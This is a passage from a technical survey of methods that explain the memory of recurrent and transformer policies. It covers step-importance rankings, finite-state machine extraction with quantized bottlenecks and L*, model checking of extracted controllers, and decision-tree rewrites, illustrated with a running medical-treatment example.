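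Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong and on two simulated robot contests, one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker and one in which a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper. EDGE had the best score in all three games for every K. The alternatives included attention weights and gradients from recurrent networks trained to predict the reward.

In a second experiment, *EDGE* identified the 30 steps that mattered most across 2,000 won episodes and made the agent act randomly at those steps in new games. In Pong, the share of wins fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best alternative. In the robot contests, it fell by 35 and 43 points, one or two points more than with attention weights. The paper's supplement gives p-values of 0.35 and 0.28 for these two differences, so they may be due to chance. It also reports a much simpler method for Pong, which picks the steps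 where the policy most strongly prefers one action over another. With 30 steps, this method lowered the share of wins by 62 points, nearly as much as EDGE.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, found the rankings less reliable. Its method trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones without changing the expected reward, and treats the steps left alone as important. In the same kind of fidelity test, it beat EDGE in every game, most clearly in those with long episodes. Randomizing the actions at 10% of the steps in the runner's contest lowered the share of wins by 36 percentage points when the steps were chosen by StateMask's ranking, and by less than 3 when they were chosen by EDGE's. Which method ranks steps better is not settled, however, since *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) reports that random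 actions at the chosen steps lowered the reward in Pong by 13% with EDGE and by 12% with StateMask.

Even a perfect ranking would not show which steps the policy remembers, because an action can affect the reward through its lasting effects on the world, even if the policy has no memory of it. Suppose the reward is the patient's health at the end, and a reactive policy treats exactly when the current test is positive. An ill patient tests positive at step 4, receives treatment and recovers. Step 4 matters for the reward, because a random action there might have left the patient ill. But the policy doesn't remember step 4, and the treatment affects the reward only through the patient's health.

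A decision can also depend on memory without affecting the patient's final health. In the simulation of Pace and colleagues, 5% of tests on healthy patients are false alarms. If a healthy patient has one at step 4, the three-test network treats at steps 4, 5 and 6, and the last two decisions depend on its memory of step 4. Since the patient was never ill, none of these treatments affects the final health, so a correct ranking by reward would put all three steps near the bottom.

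Guo and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their aim with that of researchers who extract finite-state machines from recurrent policies to learn how far actions depend on earlier states. Their fidelity test could not measure this dependence, because changing the agent's actions also changes everything that follows. A recurrent policy continues to receive observations during the random actions, so its hidden state changes along with the environment. A lower reward at the end may then come from the new situation, from information about the random steps in the hidden state, or from both.

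## Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

The recurrent tree of Pace and colleagues learns its own memory from recorded decisions. Another approach is to start from the memory of the original network. Its hidden state is a vector of continuous numbers, but the network may use it to keep track of only a few situations. If so, one can group the vectors into a small number of states and describe the policy as a finite-state machine. For the medical rule, the result should be the four-state Moore machine from earlier, here in table form:

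| State | Action | Next state after a positive test | Next state after a negative test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive now | treat | positive now | positive one step ago |
| Positive one step ago | treat | positive now | positive two steps ago |
| Positive two steps ago | treat | positive now | nothing recent |
| Nothing recent | do not treat | positive now | nothing recent |

Here is what it does, starting from "nothing recent", for a patient with six tests:

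| Test | State after the test | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| negative | nothing recent | do not treat |
| positive | positive now | treat |
| negative | positive one step ago | treat |
| negative | positive two steps ago | treat |
| negative | nothing recent | do not treat |
| positive | positive now | treat |

In the first table, the past matters only in the column for negative tests, where the next state depends on the current one. If the policy were reactive, every column would contain a single state.

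### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced a way to obtain such a machine from a trained policy. Since the early 1990s, researchers had extracted machines from recurrent networks that recognize languages, often by laying a grid over the hidden states or clustering them. Those machines were separate from the network. Koul and colleagues instead make the network's own memory discrete, so that they can run the altered network and correct it by further training. The method has six steps:

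1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and its observation features. The features are the numbers that the network's first layers compute from an observation, such as a video frame.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here every unit of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
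3. Insert both autoencoders into the original network.
4. If the altered network performs worse, fine-tune it.
5. Run the altered network and tabulate the transitions between codes.
6. Reduce the table to the smallest equivalent machine.

Koul and colleagues call the autoencoders quantized bottleneck networks. For an input x, the output is

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).

The encoder E produces numbers between −1 and 1, the middle step rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder D reconstructs x. Rounding is a problem for gradient descent because a small change in a number usually leaves the rounded value the same. The researchers therefore compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, a shortcut known as the straight-through estimator.

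The value 0 causes another difficulty. The usual function for keeping outputs between −1 and 1 is tanh, which is steepest at zero, so a small change in its input easily moves the output away from zero. Koul and colleagues use this function instead:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x).

At zero, the slopes of the two terms are 1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel and φ is flat. For large positive or negative inputs, φ still approaches 1 or −1. An input of 0.3 gives 0.29 with tanh but only 0.08 with φ. After rounding, all inputs between about −0.79 and 0.79 become 0, compared with about −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh. The researchers chose three values because a reader might interpret them as a negative influence, no influence and a positive influence.

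In the altered network, the features pass through one autoencoder before reaching the recurrent layer, and the hidden state passes through a second before the next step. If both reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the network would behave exactly as before. But all the information it carries forward now has to fit into the second autoencoder's code, and a code of B units has only 3ᴮ possible values. Two units allow nine values, which is more than the medical rule needs.

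Reconstruction is never quite perfect, and errors can build up because each hidden state depends on the previous one. Fine-tuning trains the altered network on the recorded episodes to reproduce the original network's probabilities for all actions. Koul and colleagues found this much more stable than training it to reproduce only the chosen action. The probabilities contain more information, since two networks that give treatment probabilities of 51% and 99% may choose the same action. They also tried training networks with discrete memory from scratch, but could not get good ones for Atari games.

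### From codes to a minimal machine

Each hidden-state code that occurs while the altered network runs becomes a state, and each feature code becomes an input symbol. The transition table has one row per state and one column per symbol, and usually has more rows than the policy needs. For example, the medical network might use different codes for a positive test depending on whether the previous test was positive or negative. The two codes lead to the same action now and after any further tests, so minimization merges them.

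A simple way to minimize a complete table is to group the states by action, then split a group only when the same input takes its members to different groups. For the medical machine, the three states that treat form one group, and "nothing recent" forms the other. A negative test takes "positive two steps ago" to "nothing recent" but keeps the other two states in the treating group, so "positive two steps ago" needs its own group. The same test now takes "positive one step ago" to that new group but keeps "positive now" in the treating group, so these two must also separate. All four states remain distinct, which proves that no smaller Moore machine follows the rule.

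Koul and colleagues also merge input symbols that have the same effect in every state. The simulated patients' ten irrelevant measurements might produce dozens of feature codes, but only "positive" and "negative" would remain after merging. The minimal machine therefore shows which information affects the actions and omits whatever else the network stores. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, object that minimization can also merge states that differ in meaning.

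The table has entries only for combinations of state and symbol that occurred in the recordings. The minimization algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite is meant for such incomplete tables, and it may merge two states if no recorded entry distinguishes them. Merging can therefore hide memory that the network uses. Suppose the features of the medical network include a time stamp, so that every step has its own symbol. Each column then contains a single entry, and no two states with the same action conflict. The algorithm can merge everything into two states, "treat" and "do not treat", and the current symbol alone determines which comes next. The network would look reactive although it remembers three tests. Before relying on a small machine, one should check how much of the table the recordings filled.

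### Tests with known answers

To find out whether the method recovers the right machine, Koul and colleagues built an environment called Mode Counter. It is always in one of four modes, each of which lasts a fixed number of steps, and the policy has to choose the action that belongs to the current mode. It observes only a number between 0 and 1. At some steps, the quarter of this range in which the number falls gives away the mode. At all other steps the number is random. There are three versions:

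- In Amnesia, the mode changes at every step and every observation reveals it, so the policy needs no memory.
- In Blind, the observations never reveal the mode, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the policy has to count steps.
- In Tracker, only the first observation in each mode is informative. The policy has to remember the mode and count the steps until the next informative observation.

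The networks had eight hidden units and learned by imitating the optimal policy, which they matched perfectly. Each autoencoder had a code of either four or eight units, which gives four settings per version.

| Version | States before minimization | States after | Input symbols after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amnesia | 6 to 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 12 to 13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker, three settings | 23 to 91 | 10 | 4 |
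| Tracker, four units in both codes | 58 | 50 | 4 |

The table leaves out one published result for Blind, 5 states before minimization and 10 after, which must be a misprint because minimization cannot add states. In 11 of the 12 settings, the result was exactly the known minimal machine. The exception was Tracker with the smallest codes, where the machine had 50 states and 98% accuracy. The same network made no mistakes with only one of the two autoencoders inserted, so the failure came from their combined errors.

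The number of states does not measure how much a policy depends on the past. Amnesia needs four states only because a Moore machine has at least one state for each action, and its next state depends only on the input symbol. The machine for Blind has ten states but a single input symbol, so the policy is open-loop, meaning that it follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever it observes. Blind uses memory to count steps, but it has no temporal dependence as defined earlier, because any two histories of equal length lead to the same action. Of the three policies, only Tracker has temporal dependence.

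The second test used the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. The networks had ten hidden units and classified at least 99% of the test strings correctly. Since the inputs are already discrete, only the hidden state needed an autoencoder. With a 16-unit code, the method found the known minimal machine, of two to five states, for six of the seven grammars.

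The fifth grammar accepts a string if it contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Tracking this takes four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts. The 16-unit code produced 316 states, which minimization reduced to the correct four. An 8-unit code produced 192 states, which minimization reduced only to 115, with an accuracy of 96%.

Such a small loss of accuracy can have this effect because minimization preserves all of the machine's behaviour, including its mistakes. If one copy of a state has a single wrong transition, it no longer behaves like the other copies and can't be merged with them. The states that lead to it may then have to stay separate too, as may the states that lead to those. If minimization hardly shrinks the machine, the code may therefore be too small.

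Extra states can also be a sign that the network itself is irregular. The sixth grammar accepts a string if the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough for this, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The network was not perfect on this grammar either, so some of the extra states may describe its mistakes.

*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) tested how reliable extraction is across 3,600 recurrent networks trained on formal languages. Methods that quantize the hidden states produced more stable machines than an algorithm that learns a machine by querying the network, even when the networks were only partly trained.

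### Machines for Atari games

Koul and colleagues then turned to six Atari games, for which nobody knew the right machine. The networks had 32 recurrent units. The codes were much larger than before, with 64 or 128 units for the hidden state and 100 or 400 for the features. To cover more situations, they also recorded episodes in which the network played normally for a while and then took a random action 30% of the time.

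A code of 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but only a few hundred or a few thousand occurred in play. The ranges in this table cover the four combinations of code sizes:

| Game | States before | States after | Input symbols before | Input symbols after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 373 to 383 | 3 to 4 | 371 to 374 | 10 to 12 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 26 to 49 | 24 to 33 | 1 | 1 |
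| Breakout | 1,583 to 1,898 | 8 to 11 | 1,514 to 1,874 | 27 to 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495 to 1,931 | 6 to 12 | 1,457 to 1,921 | 27 to 35 |
| Boxing | 1,173 to 2,621 | 13 to 14 | 1,167 to 2,605 | 79 to 119 |

The altered networks scored as well or nearly as well as the originals in every game except Breakout and Space Invaders. Some of the machines used either no memory or no input from the screen.

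Before minimization, the Pong table has 380 states and 374 symbols, which makes 142,120 cells. Because the games were deterministic and there were almost as many symbols as states, many symbols probably occurred in only one or two states, which would leave many cells blank. Minimization may therefore have reduced the 380 states to 4 partly by filling in blanks, and not only by merging real duplicates.

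A small machine can still be hard to interpret, because its states and symbols are codes without descriptions. In Boxing, someone has to work out what each of the roughly 100 symbols corresponds to on the screen. Koul and colleagues left this for later work.

In some tasks, even the minimal machine is too large to interpret. *A²* (Lu and Liu, 2019) extended the method to continuous observations and controls, using a network that holds an underwater platform in place against currents that can be stronger than its thrusters. Each pattern of currents is a different environment, and the minimal machine for all of them had too many states and transitions to interpret. Lu and Liu kept only the states that the network visited in many environments. In about 70% of the test episodes, the network cycled between some of these states, each corresponding to thrust at its limit. The reduced machine shows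 a recurring pattern in the network's behaviour, but it is no longer a complete surrogate that could choose actions in place of the network.

### Checking the controller against a model

A finite-state machine is also easier to verify than a network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracts a machine from a recurrent policy and proves properties of its behaviour in a given environment. The extracted machines are finite-state controllers, which differ slightly from Moore machines. In a controller, the current memory node and observation together determine the probability of each action, and another rule gives the next node. Because the observation affects the action directly, a controller often needs fewer nodes than a Moore machine needs states. The medical rule needs three nodes instead of four states, the same as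 the number of memory values in the recurrent tree.

The proof requires a model of the environment that gives the probability of every transition and the observation in every state. Carr and colleagues combine this model with the controller. Each state of the combined system pairs an environment state with a memory node. The controller determines how the agent acts, so no choices remain open and the combined system is a Markov chain. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of a system, can then compute the exact probability that a temporal formula holds by solving linear equations.

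Suppose the model for the medical machine makes each test positive with probability 0.2. In the long run, the machine is in "positive now" 20% of the time, "positive one step ago" 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time, and "positive two steps ago" 0.16 × 0.8 = 12.8% of the time. It treats in these three states, which total 48.8%, so under this model it provably treats less than half of the time.

This proof covers the extracted machine in the modelled environment, not the network. If the extraction had missed the state "positive two steps ago", the machine would treat at 36% of steps. A proof that it treats at less than 40% would be correct, but the network would still treat at 48.8%. The model of the environment can also be wrong. If 30% of real tests are positive, even the correct machine treats at 65.7% of steps. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Methods for Autonomous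 Systems* that provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system. Carr and colleagues intend the extracted controller to replace the network, so any difference between the two no longer matters, but it still matters to someone who wants to explain a network that stays in use.

When a controller fails the check, Carr and colleagues use the failure to decide what to improve. In their small example, an agent cannot distinguish between three positions and has to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller with one node that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. The model checker identifies the critical pairs of memory node and position where the controller falls short. The procedure then measures how random the controller's choices are at these pairs, using the entropy

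H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ,

where pₐ is the probability of action a and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. H is 0 if the controller always chooses the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. A high value suggests that the network has seen too little data about these situations, so it receives more training there. A low value suggests that the controller is too small. In the example, H is 0, and a second node solves the problem. The controller now moves up first and then down.

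Carr and colleagues repeated this cycle ten times on each of several navigation tasks. The controllers had between 2 and 16 nodes, and the method handled environments too large for two conventional solvers. The abstract's figure of within 2% of the optimum roughly holds for the smallest mazes and grids, but in two of the larger ones that a solver could still handle, the controllers' expected cost was 9% and 10% higher than the solver's.

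Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report later results, including a model with about four million states that took 17 hours. The next larger model ran out of time. Adding memory nodes improved the controllers at first, but the benefit usually levelled off between six and eight nodes. As with the window of a decision tree, this point gives a rough idea of how much memory is useful. But it is based on task success after retraining, so it indicates how much memory the task needs more than how much the original network used.

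### Larger recurrent policies

Recent work has kept the discrete bottleneck but changed its design. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) still inserts the three-valued autoencoder after training, and uses it to obtain controllers for tasks in which the exact model of the environment is uncertain. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify three weaknesses in that autoencoder: the number of possible nodes grows exponentially with the size of the code, memory updates cannot be random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients.

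Their replacement is a surrogate network that chooses directly among a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, it computes a probability for every node and draws the next one at random. Training replaces this draw with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, so that gradients can pass through it. The approximation gets closer to a discrete draw as training proceeds. The surrogate learns only from the original network's observations and actions, so it needs no access to the hidden state. After training, the program feeds every combination of node and observation into the surrogate and records the resulting probabilities as a controller.

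With three nodes, these controllers performed nearly as well as the original networks on environments with up to 520,000 states. In the largest, a drone task, the network succeeded with probability 0.61 and the controller with 0.58. In a target-interception task, the probabilities were 1.00 and 0.99. Hudák and colleagues compared rewards, and a controller can earn almost the same reward as a network while choosing different actions, so these results don't imply that the networks distinguish only three situations in memory.

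Three nodes were not always enough. In a harder setting, one policy must handle a family of environments and is scored by its result in the worst one. In one of these tasks, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues gave the surrogate a continuous memory instead of discrete nodes, it performed as well as the network, so the limit on memory caused the loss.

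Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, have gone furthest towards a proof about the network itself. They train recurrent controllers to imitate a known procedure, such as written addition, on a grid where the controller reads, writes and moves one cell at a time. The hidden state changes by a simple multiplication,

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁,

with one matrix A for each input symbol x. If h has a single 1 and otherwise only 0s, and so does each column of every matrix, this is exactly a finite-state machine in which the position of the 1 marks the state. In one version of the controller, every column is a set of probabilities, and training pushes them towards 0 and 1. Selecting the largest entry in each column then gives the machine. For other controllers, the program groups nearby hidden states and tries smaller and smaller distances until the transitions are consistent.

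Controllers trained on numbers of at most three digits added 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake. Papazov and colleagues proved that the machines extracted for addition and multiplication are correct for inputs of any length, and that two other machines can simulate any Turing machine on binary inputs. Testing alone could not have established this. For example, they built a 14-state machine for binary addition that matches the correct 11-state machine on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

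To extend such a proof to the network, they need a further assumption. Suppose the hidden state always stays within a distance ε of the exact state of the machine, and rounding changes each action's score by at most ρ. If the correct action leads every other by a margin μ in the exact state, the network chooses the same action as the machine whenever

μ > ε + 2ρ.

The difficulty is knowing that the bound ε holds at every step of every run, however long. Experiments support this assumption but do not prove it. The policies of Carr and colleagues have no comparable bound, and even stating the assumption for them would be hard, because there is no known correct machine to compare them with.

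### Transformers

A transformer does not pass a single hidden state from one step to the next, so it is less obvious what the machine's states should be. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the vector from which the last layer computes the output. The transformer computes this vector from the whole sequence at once, whereas a machine would reach the corresponding state one input at a time. Sequences that lead to the same state should have vectors in the same region.

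They trained small transformers, with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, on sequences of length 32 from seven formal languages, then extracted machines with a query-based algorithm. For six of the languages, they recovered the correct machine in 17 of 18 runs. The seventh was Parity, the odd-or-even rule from earlier. The transformers trained on Parity failed on longer sequences, with 46% accuracy near the end of sequences of length 100. Yet two of the three machines extracted from them were the correct two-state machine for Parity. Near the end of the long sequences, the three machines agreed with their transformers only half of the time on average. An extracted machine can therefore describe the rule a network should have learned, and match the network on short histories, without describing what the network does on long ones.

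Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers to recognize strings that consist only of 1s, but showed them only correct examples. The transformers never learned to reject anything and were wrong at all of the last ten positions in the test strings. The finite-state machines extracted from them matched their behavior perfectly and had no rejecting state, which showed what the transformers had failed to learn.

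According to Adriaensen and Maene, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and then extracts a finite-state machine from that network. The machine's states correspond to the recurrent network's hidden states, and an error in either step can make the machine behave differently from the transformer.

These transformers classify sequences rather than choose actions. In robotics, *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) extracts a machine with probabilistic transitions from demonstrations of a task. A recurrent network turns each history into a vector, and histories with similar vectors share a state. The machine describes the structure of the demonstrations, not the memory of an existing policy. The networks of Hudák and colleagues do choose actions, but they have only 32 recurrent units. None of this is strong evidence that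 extraction would work for a policy like the robot transformer of Torne and colleagues, which attends over many camera images and has no small set of input symbols.

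## Learning automata from queries and writing them as decision trees

Most of the methods in the last section read a network's hidden states and build a transition table from recorded episodes, which leaves blanks for combinations of state and input that never occurred. The L* algorithm (Angluin, 1987) runs the policy on histories it chooses, records the actions, and infers the smallest finite-state machine that reproduces them, without needing the hidden states.

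### L* on the medical rule

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the policy's action after a given history. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, meaning a history after which the machine and the policy act differently.

The algorithm keeps a table in which each row is a history and each column is a continuation, meaning further tests that might follow. Each cell holds the policy's action after the history and the continuation together. Histories with identical rows count as one state. For the medical network, L* proceeds as follows:

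1. It starts with the empty history and no continuation. The network does not treat before any test.
2. It extends the history by one test. A negative test gives the same row as before, but a positive test gives "treat", so "positive" becomes a new state.
3. It extends "positive" by one test. The network treats after either result, so no new state appears.
4. It proposes a machine with two states, which starts treating at the first positive test and never stops.
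5. The equivalence query returns a counterexample: positive, negative, negative, negative. The machine treats, but the network does not.
6. It adds the endings of the counterexample as new columns and fills them in. Any history whose row is new becomes another state.

The table now separates four histories:

| History | Action now | After one more negative test | After two more negative tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
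| no tests | do not treat | do not treat | do not treat |
| positive | treat | treat | treat |
| positive, negative | treat | treat | do not treat |
| positive, negative, negative | treat | do not treat | do not treat |

The table omits the counterexample's two longer endings because they give "do not treat" in every row. The four rows represent the four states of the Moore machine from earlier. Filling in the three columns for these rows and all their one-test extensions requires querying the network for its action after 19 different histories, none longer than six tests.

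Some of these queries show temporal dependence directly. For example, the network treats after "positive, negative" but not after "negative, negative". Without the counterexample, however, L* would have missed the time limit and stopped at the machine that treats forever.

### Finding counterexamples in a recurrent network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to recurrent networks that accept or reject sequences of symbols. The medical network is one of these if "accept" means "treat". Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the sequence in question. Equivalence queries are much harder because there are infinitely many sequences to compare, and Weiss and colleagues think that answering them exactly is likely to be intractable.

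One could compare the network and the machine on random sequences, but this is slow when they differ only rarely. Weiss and colleagues instead build a second, rougher machine from the network. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat each region as a state, and explore both machines side by side. When the two conflict, the program runs the network on the sequences in question:

- If the network contradicts the L* machine, the sequence is a counterexample, and L* continues from there.
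- If the network agrees with the L* machine, the division into regions is too coarse, and the program splits a region in two.

The L* machine passes when no conflicts remain. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network's output confirms it, but a pass is weaker evidence. Suppose the medical network's hidden states fall into only two regions, one where it treats and one where it does not. The program works out a region's transitions from the first hidden state it finds there. In the treating region, this is the state right after a positive test, and one more test of either kind leads back to the same region. The rough machine therefore treats forever, just like the first L* machine, so the two agree and the wrong machine passes.

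To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues cut the space along ten dimensions at the first split, which gives up to 1,024 regions. Even so, the program once accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly.

The method worked well on networks that had learned a simple rule. It found the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. It also recovered the exact language for 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages. An older method, which splits the range of every hidden dimension in half beforehand, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

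Some rules, such as checking that parentheses balance, have no finite machine because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. Here each machine was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The search reached depth eight within its 400 seconds, compared with two or three when the counterexamples came from random sequences. The number of states in such a machine depends on how long the search ran, so it does not measure the network's memory.

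Another network had learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. As L* accounted for strings that hardly anyone would type, the machine grew to 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training data.

### Histories without an action

In a real task, many histories cannot occur. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) adapts L* to take advantage of this. The method starts from a strategy computed by Storm, a model checker, rather than from a neural network. Storm computes the strategy from a complete model of a partially observable task. The strategy assigns an action to each belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. Since each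 history leads to one belief, the strategy amounts to a large table that maps histories to actions.

Equivalence is easier to check for such a table than for a network. If there are finitely many beliefs, the program compares the machine with the strategy on one history for each belief. Two symbols mark histories that have no action: "don't care" if the history cannot occur, and "don't know" if it can occur but Storm stopped exploring before it computed an action.

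When the machine agrees with the strategy, the program uses the "don't care" entries to merge nodes that never require different actions. This can remove memory from the machine. Suppose every medical episode ends two steps after the first positive test. Then no history contains a positive test followed by three negative ones, so the two-state machine that treats forever is correct on every history that occurs. The merged machine therefore loses the three-test limit, although a network trained on longer episodes might still have it.

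Bork and colleagues fill in the "don't know" entries with one of two heuristics:

- **Copying frequencies:** The machine chooses at random, with probabilities based on how often its other nodes choose each action for the same observation. In the medical controller with three memory nodes, two nodes treat after a negative test and one does not. A fourth node with an unknown action would therefore treat with probability 2/3.
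- **Merging:** The program treats "don't know" as "don't care" and merges nodes again, which gives a smaller machine.

More than 80% of the machines had fewer than ten nodes. Bork and colleagues highlight a reduction from 4,517 states to 12 nodes, but the 12-node machine comes from the merging heuristic. The machine that reproduces Storm's strategy exactly has 16 nodes.

### When the machine performs better than the strategy

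The heuristics can considerably improve or worsen performance. The table shows four of the benchmark tasks, with the number of states or nodes in brackets.

| Task | Storm's strategy | Exact machine | Copying frequencies | Merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| problem-storm-extended (lower is better) | 3,009 (64) | 3,009 (61) | 98 (62) | 98 (1) |
| maze-alex (lower is better) | 8.77 (29) | 8.77 (16) | 22.2 (16) | 7.09 (8) |
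| grid-avoid-4-0 (higher is better) | 0.80 (10) | 0.80 (5) | 0.93 (6) | 0.71 (3) |
| network (higher is better) | 160.09 (19) | 160.09 (5) | 157.92 (6) | 76.96 (4) |

Neither heuristic is reliably better, so Bork and colleagues suggest running both and keeping the better result. Their results also include a puzzling entry for the stand-tiger-95 task, where the supposedly exact machine earns 20.41 but Storm's strategy earns 50.38.

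The first row raises the question of whether a machine that improves on a strategy still explains it. The exact machine has 61 nodes, while the improved one has only one and therefore no memory. Merging never changes an action that the strategy specifies, so one node must be enough for all of those actions, and the other 60 only track where Storm stopped exploring and a fallback strategy takes over. The fallback accounts for the difference between 3,009 and 98.

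The one-node machine thus accurately explains the decisions that Storm computed and shows that they need no memory. However, it poorly explains the controller that would run, which includes the fallback, because it gets both the memory and the cost wrong.

A neural network produces an action after every history, even one unlike any in its training, so a surrogate that performs better than the network must choose a different action after at least one history. Such a surrogate can hide the mistakes that a reviewer most needs to find. For example, the racing program of Verma and colleagues finished races in which the network crashed.

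*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* replaces the queries of L* with searches through a fixed set of recordings for steps with similar histories. It reports that a controller built this way from FLOWER, a trained robot policy, completed a sequence of five tasks in 96.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% for FLOWER itself. But the automaton supplies only an average action for each transition, and a second network then corrects that action using the current observation. The higher success rate is therefore little evidence about what FLOWER remembers.

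### Writing a controller as decision trees

A finite-state controller with only two nodes can still be unreadable if there are thousands of observations. Each node has an action table and a transition table, and both can have a row for every observation or even every pair of successive observations. Azeem and colleagues rewrite each table as a decision tree.

In the example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze and can observe only which directions are open and a few special signals, such as reaching the goal. Cells with the same open directions look identical to the mouse and share a colour. The controller starts in node 0 and switches to node 1 when the next observation is green or white.

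| Observation | Action in node 0 | Action in node 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blue | up | down |
| yellow | left | right |
| green | (switches to node 1) | right |
| white | (switches to node 1) | down |

The mouse needs memory on blue and yellow cells because its action there depends on whether it has already come across a green or white cell. The original tables list each observation as a row of seven yes-or-no values, such as "can go left", while the trees test only the values that affect a decision. None of the trees tests "can go up", so a reader can see that it is irrelevant, which is hard to tell from the tables.

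The trees grow until every leaf contains a single action or a single next node, so they reproduce the controller exactly. Azeem and colleagues converted 29 controllers learned with the method of Bork and colleagues. On average, the transition tables had 5.5 times as many rows as their trees had nodes, and the action tables had 1.7 times as many. A few extreme cases raise the average for transitions, where the median is 2.9. Three controllers have only one node, so a single leaf replaces the whole transition table, which in one case had 4,912 rows.

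For 11 larger controllers, from tasks where the policy must be certain to reach its goal, the average reductions were 13.5 for transitions and again 1.7 for actions. Some of these trees are still far too large to read, and the largest set of transition trees has 19,551 nodes.

Small trees do not always make the behaviour obvious either. In one task, a rover has to cross a slippery grid without running out of fuel. At the first node, the rover goes south, east, north until it meets a wall, and west until it meets a wall. Azeem and colleagues could read these rules from the tree, but had to work out that the rover was going in circles, returning to its fuel station until it reached a second one.

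They also converted a controller for treating heart disease. Its first node orders an electrocardiogram and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later nodes choose between treatments at random where Storm stopped exploring. The trees show the probabilities of these choices, which have no medical basis.

### The memory state as a variable

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses one tree for the whole controller and includes the memory state among its variables. For the medical rule, such a tree could first test whether the current result is positive and then whether the memory state is at least 1. The tree is readable because the memory state in our example is the number of negative tests through which treatment should continue.

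Kinská and colleagues admit that the memory states in their program are "opaque numbers without any further context", and that the numbering may change from run to run. If the medical states 0, 1 and 2 became 1, 0 and 2, the tree would need two threshold tests to identify the state in which treatment has ended, and neither test would mean anything to a reader. They propose using automata whose states have descriptions, which Storm does not yet support. So far, they have built trees with memory only for a few hand-made examples, and their main evaluation does not include these trees.

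The ε in the program's name is the performance loss the user allows. The program leaves out decisions that have little effect on the result, and Storm checks that the loss stays within ε. With ε set to 0.01, the tree shrank to a single leaf on 18 of 38 benchmarks, all for controllers without memory.

This guarantee covers performance but not the choice of actions. If continuing treatment after a negative test hardly affected patients' health, a tree for the medical controller could omit it and lose all temporal dependence. Even with ε set to zero, the program can leave out decisions that make no difference to the result.

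### Starting from a neural policy

Few methods in this section start from a neural network that chooses actions. Hudák and colleagues start from one, and they tested an automata-learning algorithm named Alergia in addition to their surrogate network. Alergia learns from recorded runs instead of queries. It arranges the runs as a tree in which each branch is a history, then merges branches if a statistical test finds no difference in the actions that follow. The resulting controllers had between 4 and 20 nodes on average and performed nearly as well as the networks on most tasks. In the drone task, for example, a five-node controller did as well as the three-node controller from the surrogate network.

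Alergia recovers the finite controller behind a policy, if one exists, when it has enough data. Otherwise, it can merge histories that the network distinguishes. For example, if only 2% of medical tests are positive, the recordings may contain too few patients with a positive result two steps ago for Alergia's statistical test to detect that the network treats them differently, whereas L* would query the network on those histories directly.

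L* needs a small set of possible observations. The method of Bork and colleagues starts with a table that has a column for each observation and at least as many rows. One of the tasks that Hudák and colleagues used has about 158,000 observations, so the first table would have about 25 billion cells.

| Method | Starts from | Neural network? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weiss and colleagues | a recurrent network that accepts or rejects sequences | yes |
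| Bork and colleagues | a strategy computed by Storm | no |
| Azeem and colleagues | a finite-state controller from a solved model | no |
| Kinská and colleagues | a model that Storm solves | no |
| Hudák and colleagues, with Alergia | recorded runs of a recurrent policy | yes |
| *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* | demonstrations or a trained robot policy | in some experiments |

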